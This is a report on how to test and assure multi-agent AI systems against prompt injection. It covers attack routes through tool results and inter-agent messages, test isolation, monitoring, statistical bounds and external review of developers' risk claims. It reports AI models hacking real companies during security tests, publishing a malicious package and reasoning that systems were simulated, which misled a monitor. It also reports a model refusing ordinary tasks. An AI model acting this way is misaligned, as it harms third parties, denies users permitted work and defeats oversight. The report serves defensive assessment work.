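Companies often combine both kinds of defence. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried 14 attack routes on a six-agent system that analyses financial filings. Three routes go through the user's input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator's coordination of the other agents. When the system's only defence was written instructions to resist, 31.2% of all injection attempts succeeded. Attacks through tool results succeeded most often, at 43%.

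Four defences together lowered the overall rate to 4.2%:

- Signed messages carry a record of which agents contributed to them.
- A check at each agent boundary examines a message's format and length and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- Tool permissions match each agent's role.
- An anomaly detector looks for unusual patterns of communication.

The permissions stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. But permissions alone reduced the success rate of attacks delivered through tool results only from 43% to 34%, because a hijacked agent can still misuse the tools its role allows.

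Signing appears to have worked much better, with attacks through messages falling from 31% to 2.8%, but this result is harder to explain. An honest agent that relays hostile text signs the message itself, so a valid signature would not have stopped the company assistant's leak. The record of contributors may have caused most of the drop, which an assessor could check by testing signatures and records separately.

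Paul and Nandy tested models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). For each route, they report the highest attack success rate among the three, so the overall 31.2% may not describe any single system. With all four defences, their rates by category average about 3.2% across the 14 routes, not the overall 4.2%, and they don't explain the difference. They refined their attacks against the written instructions but used a fixed set of 50 texts per route, and they accept that adaptive attackers might do better. The large drop is therefore good evidence that the combined defences block known attacks, but weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who studies them.

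### False alarms

Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless text, and their example workflow contains 15 messages between agents. If the rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 29% of harmless workflows would set off at least one false alarm. An assessor should therefore report false alarms per task as well as per message.

Filters can also behave differently on the text that agents read than on ordinary text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool results and found false-alarm rates from 0% to over 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool results in AgentDojo. Those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. A vendor's false-alarm rate for ordinary text is therefore a poor guide, and the company should test a candidate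 filter on its own harmless complaints and database results.

False alarms reduce the work that the system completes. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector lowered GPT-4o's benign task success from 69.0% to 41.5%, and it notes that studies of defences for agents' memory rarely measure such losses. Agents that review other agents can be as disruptive. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), a language model that reviewed debates between agents blocked 17–54% of harmless debates, depending on the subject.

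A detector may have a low false-alarm rate only because it covers few attacks. Chen and colleagues ran nine detectors on computer activity from 55 attacks and 60 harmless sessions. The only one that caught all 55 attacks also flagged 58 of the harmless sessions. The two with the fewest false alarms, three each, could classify only 23 of the attacks.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the detector flags it only after the harm is done, which is the right rule for an irreversible leak. But its "defence success rate" also includes runs in which the agent ignored the planted instruction on its own. A tester has to repeat the attacks with the detector switched off to find out what it adds.

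### Why stopping an attack does not undo it

Even if the gate blocks the messenger's email and staff delete the hostile complaint, the attacker's instruction may still be in a case note that another agent saved, and the orchestrator may already have assigned a task based on it. Yang and colleagues point out that recovery means finding every copy, withdrawing delegated powers, repairing the data and then confirming that the protected property holds again. The company also can't assume that its filter kept the instruction out of memory, because *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing prompt-injection defences only partly cover attacks on memory.

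Marking a saved note as invalid may not stop agents from acting on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave memory systems a withdrawn company policy and its replacement, then asked nine models to make a decision. In the two set-ups that returned the withdrawn policy, one of which did so only with a non-default setting, agents took the newly forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, while a filter in the memory store that held back withdrawn records lowered it to zero. The study used the company's own old policies, but an attacker's note could still affect agents in the same way after being marked invalid.

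Restoring an earlier version of the whole system has a different weakness, because it can't undo emails already sent or payments already made. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, forced 96 workflows to fail between an outside action, such as a payment, and the system saving its progress. When the system acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically by repeating the action under the same approval. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Changing the order can't solve this, so either the outside service has to recognise a repeated request or the system has to keep a lasting record of what it has already done.

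### A recovery test

To test recovery, Chen and colleagues backed up an agent's files, made one legitimate update, corrupted the files, restored the backup, and checked that the agent worked. Restoration succeeded for all eight kinds of corruption they tried when the agent could not access the backup. When the agent's account could delete the backup and the attack did so, there was nothing to restore. Every successful restoration also erased the legitimate update.

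For the company assistant, an assessor could extend the test to messages and delegated tasks, using a practice copy of the system with a stand-in for the email service:

1. Back up the database, the shared memory and the list of pending tasks to a place that no agent can change.
2. Make five ordinary updates and keep a list of them.
3. Plant a complaint containing a unique test address. Let the agents run until its effects have reached a case note, a customer record and a pending task.
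4. Start new sessions with ordinary requests, and measure how often an agent tries to email the test address.
5. Delete the complaint and ask staff to follow the company's recovery procedure.
6. Search every store for the test address, including summaries and copies, and check the customer record, pending tasks and unused permits.
7. Repeat the sessions from step 4.
8. Check whether the five ordinary updates survived, and whether any legitimate email went out twice or not at all.

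The search in step 6 can miss a paraphrase that leaves out the address, so the new sessions in step 7 are essential. Their number should depend on the rate found in step 4. If the planted note worked in 20% of sessions, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no attempt in ten sessions even if the recovery had removed nothing. With twenty sessions, that chance falls to about 1%.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording which stores and copies the team checked, which it could not reach, and whether the removed text still had any effect. A supplier's copy of the messages, for example, might be out of reach. There may also be no recovery procedure to test. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. If the procedure is missing, the assessor should report that as a finding, even if the gate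 blocked every attack.

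## When do results from a test environment hold in deployment?

Testers attack a practice copy of the company assistant because a successful attack on the live system could leak real records. How far their results apply to the live system depends on whether the models behave the same way in a test as in live use, whether the copy includes every kind of agent the live system will meet, and whether the live system has changed since the test.

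### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when their surroundings look like a test. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in MultiAgentDojo, none of which contained an attack. They suggest this may be an artefact of the benchmark. The original AgentDojo is built around prompt injection, so the model may associate the setting with attacks and refuse requests that it would accept in an office.

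The count of 52 can't be the number of tasks that failed in the unprotected system, because Fable 5 completed 67 of the 97 there. It may combine refusals from several configurations, or include runs in which one agent refused but the task still succeeded.

Refusals of this kind make a model look less useful than it would be in normal work, and can also make it look more secure. Suppose a model refuses half of the attacked tasks before it reads the planted text, and the attack works in 2% of the rest. The measured attack success rate is 1%, but staff whose requests never trigger a refusal face a rate of 2%. An assessor can avoid this by counting refusals separately and also reporting the attack success rate for runs in which the model read the planted text.

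A model may also take more risks in a test if it concludes that nothing there is real. In September 2026, Anthropic published experiments based on an incident in which one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked real systems during a security test. Anthropic put several models in a simulation of that situation, where they could complete their task only by exceeding its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%.

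In every harmful run, Mythos 5's written reasoning described some part of the situation as fake. In 76% of these runs, the reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but whoever the model dealt with as bots or actors. These rates may be higher than the models would show on real systems, because the environment really was simulated. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them further.

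A model's statement that it is in a test doesn't prove that this belief caused its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the original Mythos 5 incident from several points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An assessor therefore shouldn't dismiss a harmful run just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

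Anthropic also warns of the opposite bias, where a model recognises an evaluation and behaves better because of it, which would make a system look safer than it is. These experiments did not measure how often that happens. They also used single agents in hacking exercises, so their rates don't apply to an office assistant.

An assessor could run the same requests and attacks on the company assistant in two settings, one with customers called "Test User 1" and wording from a well-known benchmark, and the other with realistic complaints and invented names. If the refusal or leak rates differ, the obvious signs of a test are affecting the result, and the realistic setting is the better guide. If the rates match, the models may still have recognised both settings as tests.

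### Agents that join or create others

Most test systems keep the same agents throughout. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, and 42 of them did this. The other two let agents create a limited number of new agents, all under one administrator. Current benchmarks therefore mostly begin after someone has decided which agents to admit and how far to trust them. They provide little evidence about how an unknown agent gets in, how trust in it changes, or whether removing it ends its access.

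Suppose the company lets a courier firm's agent join the assistant to answer questions about deliveries. The company doesn't choose that agent's model or instructions, can't read its internal logs, and may not find out when the courier changes it. Excluding compromised agents from the scope was defensible while the company ran all four agents itself, but it now leaves out a realistic attacker. A message could also lose the record of who wrote it, or what it was allowed to authorise, as it passes between the two firms' systems.

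Yang and colleagues recommend testing the whole period from an agent's discovery and admission to its removal. For the courier's agent, the tester could:

- try to register an impostor under the courier's name
- send instructions through the genuine agent that go beyond delivery questions
- remove the agent, then check whether its permits, saved notes and unfinished tasks still have any effect.

Open membership can also invalidate a guarantee that held during the test. The classical limit is that fewer than a third of voting agents may be compromised, so a group of seven can tolerate two. If the attacker can register two more, or if the two compromised agents can each create another with a vote, four of nine are compromised and the guarantee no longer applies. Giving each organisation one vote would help, but only if the company can verify who runs each agent.

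Agents that create other agents make testing harder, even when one company controls them all. A new agent may inherit its parent's instructions and access, as in the OpenClaw experiments, and may keep running after its parent stops. A tester can plant an instruction in the parent, let the parent create several agents, shut the parent down, and then check whether any surviving agent follows the instruction or still uses the parent's access.

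A test in which the orchestrator creates three helper agents may not predict what happens when it creates 50 on a busy day. Reid and colleagues suggest increasing the number of agents in a simulation to look for points where the group's behaviour changes sharply.

### Changes that call for a retest

Even an accurate copy of the deployed system goes out of date when that system changes. Reid and colleagues argue that changing an agent's instructions or adding a tool effectively makes it a different agent to test. Rerunning every test after each small edit would be expensive, so the company needs to decide in advance which changes require which tests.

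| Change | Why the old result may not apply | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings or instructions | The new version may resist some attacks better and others worse. | The full attack plan with new variants, and the ordinary tasks |
| A new or altered tool | It may open another way out for data, and its description is new text for the model. | Every route to the new action, and a sample of the old routes |
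| A wider permission | An attack that succeeds no more often can do more damage. | Attacks on the newly available data or action, and forged calls to the tool |
| More or longer-lasting memory | Live sessions may load old notes, while test sessions started empty. | Attacks over two sessions, using a copy of the memory as it now stands |
| A new agent | It adds routes to and from every agent it can reach. | Those routes, and the agent's admission and removal |

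A newer model is not always safer than an older one. When Anthropic replayed one incident up to a harmful step, Opus 5 always declined to continue. In a replay of another incident, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. These replays sampled only one next step after another model's actions, so they are weak evidence about complete runs. But they show why a company shouldn't assume that every earlier test result still holds after an upgrade.

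Some changes happen without anyone at the company deciding to make them. Memory fills up through normal use, so the company needs a date for the next test as well as a list of events that trigger one. Suppliers can add or rewrite tools, so software should regularly compare the live tools and their descriptions with the tested ones.

Medical device makers already face expectations of this kind. Mirto and colleagues cite binding EU rules on monitoring devices after sale and US guidance on setting out changes to AI-enabled devices in advance.

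If the company's email supplier adds a function that creates forwarding rules, a planted complaint could lead the messenger to create a rule that copies all future mail to an outsider. The gate described earlier checks the recipients of each email the messenger sends, so it would miss copies that the mail server forwards later. The test's checker could also miss the attack, because the run may end before any mail is forwarded. The checker has to inspect the account's forwarding rules as well as its sent mail.

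Untrusted data from all three sources can reach the new action. Testing 20 attack variants 10 times each from every source takes 600 runs, plus 30 harmless runs to confirm that the function works. The messenger's model also reads a new tool description, which might affect its behaviour elsewhere, so the retest includes each of the 20 variants once on the six old routes, adding 120 runs. If the change caused leaks in 1% of runs on those routes, there would be about a 70% chance of seeing at least one leak in the 120 runs.

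The company could avoid most of this work by not giving the messenger permission to create rules. An assessor would then send forged calls to confirm that the server refuses them. If the company also hides the function from the model, the messenger's input stays the same as in the original test.

### Tests that reached real systems

A test environment can also be more connected to the outside world than its designers intended. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026) and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. It disclosed a fourth in September.

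All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Each run used a single agent, so the incidents show what can go wrong with a test environment but not how groups of agents behave.

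In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

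Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

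The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried to abandon the task when its target became unavailable, and later made seven more attempts to abandon it. It could not end the run, and it broke into outside systems.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it shouldn't have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

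Other companies' models entered real systems through the same set-up. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports Meta's statement that an error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Irregular replied that this was the issue Anthropic had already disclosed. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and said it had contacted those affected. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and that it stopped when it identified the companies as real.

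These cases show that one supplier's error can affect several customers at once. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Because the cases have a common cause, they can't show how often tests in general reach outside systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allows open internet access in some tests to find out what models can do, and Irregular told CyberScoop that full testing requires some access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during such a test. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and, according to OpenAI, contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for months, which suggests how much live monitoring of network traffic can help.

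### How to isolate a test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for firms that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. Each task should be solvable, because models that can't finish a task often look for other ways to do it.

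The practices also cover how instructions are worded. If a connection is open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false, and a model told this may treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise.

For the company assistant, the testers would replace the email service and websites with stand-ins, use practice credentials, and block all other outgoing traffic. They would then try to reach an outside address from every machine in the test. They shouldn't add an instruction forbidding outside emails, because it could lower the leak rate they are trying to measure. They also shouldn't tell the agents that the test is a simulation, because that could change the agents' behaviour and make them more reckless if the isolation failed.

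A live monitor should stop the run if anything gets out of the test environment, but a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor designed to review runs afterwards. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, in which the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught the internal model's incident, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm it caused and written about it. An assessor could therefore check each run both with and without the reasoning.

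### From simulation to limited release

No single test environment is both perfectly safe and perfectly realistic. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more possible harm than the last:

1. Simplified simulations give early signs of how the agents interact.
2. Sealed tests add realistic tools, data and limits.
3. A pilot uses the real system on a small scale, with extra controls and more human oversight.
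4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

If results from one stage contradict those from the previous stage, the team should find out why before moving on. Suppose the company assistant refuses 1% of ordinary requests in the sealed test but 8% in the pilot. The test requests may have been too simple, or the live memory may contain something that the copy lacked. Either explanation would also cast doubt on the attack results.

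Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of 4, a 0.5% failure rate in simulation would mean planning for 2% in deployment. If the simulation found no failures, multiplying the rate would still give zero, so the company could instead multiply the highest failure rate that is plausible given the runs. The choice of factor is a judgement. The method suits ordinary faults better than attacks, because an attacker can search for a text that works and keep using it.

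A pilot can also make the system look safer than it will be later. Reid and colleagues warn that close human oversight may hide coordination problems that emerge once people step back. If staff must approve every email to outsiders during the company's pilot, the number of leaks depends on the staff's review as well as the agents' behavior. The company should also count the forbidden emails that the agents proposed, since those might go out once the approval step ends.

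Monitoring after release can show how often ordinary faults occur, what real complaints contain, and whether failures become more common as memory fills up. It can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. But it can't show that the assistant resists an attack that nobody has tried. A month without alerts may mean there were no attacks or the monitor missed them. To help tell these apart, the company can plant harmless test complaints that ask the assistant to email an address the company controls, then count how many the monitor detects.

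Searching old logs can miss incidents too. Anthropic's first search missed the runs that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. But both searches took place after the damage, and the two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Irreversible actions, such as emailing customer records to an outsider, still need a control that can stop them before they happen.

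## What does a clean result allow an assessor to claim?

Suppose the company puts the gate in front of the messenger, and all 1,200 attack runs in the written scope then finish without a breach. The runs support a much narrower claim than the one the company would like to announce, which is that outsiders' text can't turn the assistant against its users. An assessor can work out how much narrower the claim is.

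### What zero successes rule out

If every attack succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which can be high even when *p* is above zero. Statisticians therefore often find the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, and treat higher values as implausible. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives this 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for more than a few dozen runs.

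| Independent runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

The first row applies to the five failed OMNI-LEAK attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran against agents protected by CaMeL. The last row applies to the company's plan if its runs are independent. At a rate of 0.25%, 25 in 10,000 attacks would still succeed.

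That bound is also an average over six routes. Each route had only 200 runs, so its own bound is 1.5%. If five routes never failed and the sixth failed 1.5% of the time, the average would be 0.25%, but an attacker could use the sixth. An assessor should report a bound for each route as well as the overall figure.

The runs may not be independent either. The plan runs each of its 120 attack variants ten times. If a variant gives the same result every time, nine of its ten runs add no information. The 1,200 runs then count as only 120, and the bound rises to 2.5% overall and 14% for each route.

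Most systems probably fall in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of repeats per variant and ρ measures how closely the repeats agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With ρ = 0.5, the 1,200 runs count as about 218, and the bound is 1.4%.

The assessor can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every run had the same outcome. The assessor could estimate it by running the same variants with the gate off, when some may succeed, or assume the cautious value of 1. The variants can also resemble one another, and twenty complaints that reword a single idea are closer to one test than to twenty.

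More runs would not solve the problem of untested attacks. The *p* in the formula is an average over the kind of attack that the testers wrote, with their skills and their knowledge of the system. A real attacker doesn't pick a text at random from that collection. If one complaint in a million defeats the assistant every time, the 1,200 runs would almost certainly miss it, and the bound of 0.25% would still be correct, because one in a million is far below it. But an attacker who found that complaint would succeed on every attempt.

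Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to show how large this difference can be. The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that attacks written in this way succeed against this version in fewer than 2.5% of runs, but it can't extend that figure to attacks in general.

### A frequent small leak and a rare large payment

A success rate doesn't measure how much damage each success does. Suppose the company also lets the assistant pay suppliers, and the assistant handles 100,000 ordinary tasks a year. It has two faults that can occur without an attacker. It sometimes tells the courier a customer's order history, and it very occasionally pays a large sum to the wrong account and the company can't get the money back.

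| | Small leak | Wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 task in 50 | 1 task in 5 million |
| Cost each time | £5 | £500,000 |
| Average cost per year | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Cost in a year when it happens | About £10,000 | At least £500,000 |

A report that gave only the average cost would rank these faults as equal. The company can budget for the leaks. The payment has a 2% chance of happening each year, but it could put the company out of business.

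A single safety score can almost completely hide the payment fault. Rabanser and colleagues' score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. If the leak has a severity of 0.01 and the payment has a severity of 1, the leaks lower the score by 0.0002 and the payments by 0.0000002. The assistant's score rounds to 0.9998 with or without the payment fault. If the company fixed only the leaks, the score would be almost 1 even though the payment fault remained.

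Testing can't show that such a rare fault is absent. After 1,200 ordinary tasks without a wrong payment, the upper bound on the fault rate is 0.25%, which would still allow 250 wrong payments a year. Lowering the bound to one in 5 million would take about 15 million clean runs. A £1,000 limit on any payment that no person has approved would reduce the damage without anyone estimating the rate. The limit matters even more during an attack, because an attacker who learns how to trigger a rare fault can trigger it repeatedly.

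For each level of severity, an assessor should therefore report the number of breaches, the upper bound, and whether anyone can undo the harm. For irreversible harms, the report should also name the control that limits the damage if the agents fail.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case consists of a claim, the argument for it, and evidence from design and tests to support each step. Engineers have long used assurance cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Mirto and colleagues found that research on regulating agent systems relies mainly on assurance cases and analysis of regulations.

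For example, an assessor might claim that no outside text (web pages, incoming email and the fields that customers write) can make the assistant send customer records out. The argument is that records can leave by only two routes, and that outside text can't cause either one to deliver records to someone who shouldn't have them.

| Step | Rests on | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
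| 1. Records can leave only through the messenger's email tool or the reader's requests for web pages. | Design | Network settings that block all other outgoing traffic | Someone adds a tool or connection. |
| 2. The email tool sends only to recipients that staff chose on the form. | Design | The gate's code, and forged calls that the tool refused | A call can bypass the gate. |
| 3. The addresses stored for those recipients are genuine. | Tests | 600 clean runs that tried to change a record | An attack unlike those tested changes an address. |
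| 4. An email to one customer contains no other customer's records. | Tests | Runs in which a complaint asks for other customers' records in the reply | An attack unlike those tested adds records to a reply. |
| 5. The reader opens only sites on a fixed list, and their owners don't reveal which addresses it requested. | Design for the list; an assumption about suppliers for the owners | Server settings, and contracts with the site owners | A listed site publishes its visitor logs. |
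| 6. The email supplier delivers each message only to its listed recipients. | An assumption about a supplier | The contract, and a daily comparison of the tool's functions | The supplier adds automatic forwarding. |

Writing out step 4 reveals a gap in the gate, which checks an email's recipients but not its content. If the attacker is a customer whose complaint needs an answer, staff will address the reply to the attacker themselves. The planted text then only has to make the orchestrator include other customers' records in that reply. The original 1,200 runs would support step 4 only if some of them had tried this attack.

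Steps 3 and 4 rest on tests, so they can't support the word "can" in the claim. The 600 runs that tried to change a record put an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of that failure, or 4.9% if repeats of a test always give the same result, and only for similar attacks. The company could weaken its claim to match, or it could move both steps into software. Staff would confirm every change of address on a screen that no agent controls, and the software would track where each part of an email came from so that the tool could refuse to send one customer's records to another. The claim would then hold whatever the planted text said, provided that the software worked and the suppliers behaved as assumed.

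Even when a step relies on the system's design, the assessor needs to state exactly what that design guarantees. For example, control-flow integrity alone would not stop a planted address or an extra record.

### Criticisms of assurance cases

A long argument can look stronger than it is. If an assessor is 95% sure of each step in a six-step argument, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six steps hold is only 74%. Identifying the least certain step helps because further testing is most useful there.

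Several lines of evidence for the same step can also have a common weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a real argument of this kind about misalignment, meaning model behaviour or aims that the developer did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that unknown, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, the training methods used, and tests of the finished models. On its own, each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

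Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are fairly independent. But a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could weaken at least two of these reasons at once, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests. The report lists this possibility among its limitations. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had made it the main point of disagreement in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. An assurance case can address this by listing, for each piece of evidence, what else would fail if that evidence were wrong.

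Critics also object that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review three years later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. Defenders of safety cases reply that this was a bad one, and that the answer is to pay someone else to look for flaws in the argument. That person could start with the last column of the table above.

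A well-reasoned case can also contain a false premise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Any argument that assumed the filters covered every conversation would have been wrong for those eleven months. To catch a similar failure in the company assistant, someone could send the email tool a forged call every day and check that the tool still refuses it.

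Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for outsiders to audit safety cases are premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Models may also have learned to do well on the alignment benchmarks without being any safer, so an auditor would be checking one expert judgement against another.

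This objection is much stronger for Anthropic's claim than for the company's. Anyone with the mail server's logs can tell whether a customer's record went to the wrong address, but nobody can tell from a log whether a model has hidden aims. Even for Anthropic's claim, a written case lets readers see which steps depend on judgement.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's report put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" as of mid-July, up from "very low" in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this rating was right. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, which may not be true of later models. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and the training meant to make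 its models behave as intended.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The two judgements are compatible because a conclusion can be right even if the evidence for it would have looked much the same had the conclusion been wrong. Similarly, 1,200 clean runs are strong evidence only if an insecure assistant would probably have failed some of them. If no agent ever retrieved the planted complaints, an insecure assistant would have passed too.

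Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had seen only the public evidence would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

The same thing happened with the report's section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up below a factor of 2. The private version's central estimate was also just below 2, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had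 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What assessors can see and publish

The misalignment review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter their conclusions.

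METR had much more access for a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free for the work.

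This access gave METR better evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

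The company's assessor could ask for the same right. If the company won't publish the gate's code, the assessor can still state in the report that step 2 depends on code that outsiders haven't seen.

Giving an outsider access can also reveal problems directly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the test runs containing the fourth break-in, which their first search had missed, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

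An assessor's access also determines which steps of an assurance case they can support. Someone who can only send requests to the company assistant can repeat the 1,200 runs but can't confirm steps 1 and 2. Confirming those steps requires the network settings, the gate's code and permission to send forged calls.

Independence is harder to establish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a METR team and sets conditions for evaluators, such as holding no equity in the company they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR falls well short of real independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would require METR to withdraw.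 He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR's later reviews were critical enough to suggest that these ties have not silenced it. But METR still has no authority to make Anthropic fix the problems it reports. The company's assessor would be in a similar position if the team that built the assistant chose and paid the assessor and could withhold the findings. Reporting to the board would help, and so would giving enough detail for another assessor to repeat the tests.

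### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, though bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. Banks' own practice is also one way to decide who accepts a risk. Many banks separate the people who build or use a model from those who check it, and make senior managers responsible for the outcome.

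In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on this practice that called for "effective challenge" by people with the incentives, competence and influence to question a model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks, announced the replacement of that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring, suppliers' products, and clear roles and responsibilities. The FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a continued emphasis on clear accountability and independent challenge.

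The guidance doesn't apply to systems like the company assistant. According to the OCC, it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and the supervisors plan to ask for public comment on how banks use them. The guidance is also not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG (2026) notes that they can still criticise a bank if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A bank therefore can't cite the guidance as approval for a group of agents, but any company can use the separation of roles.

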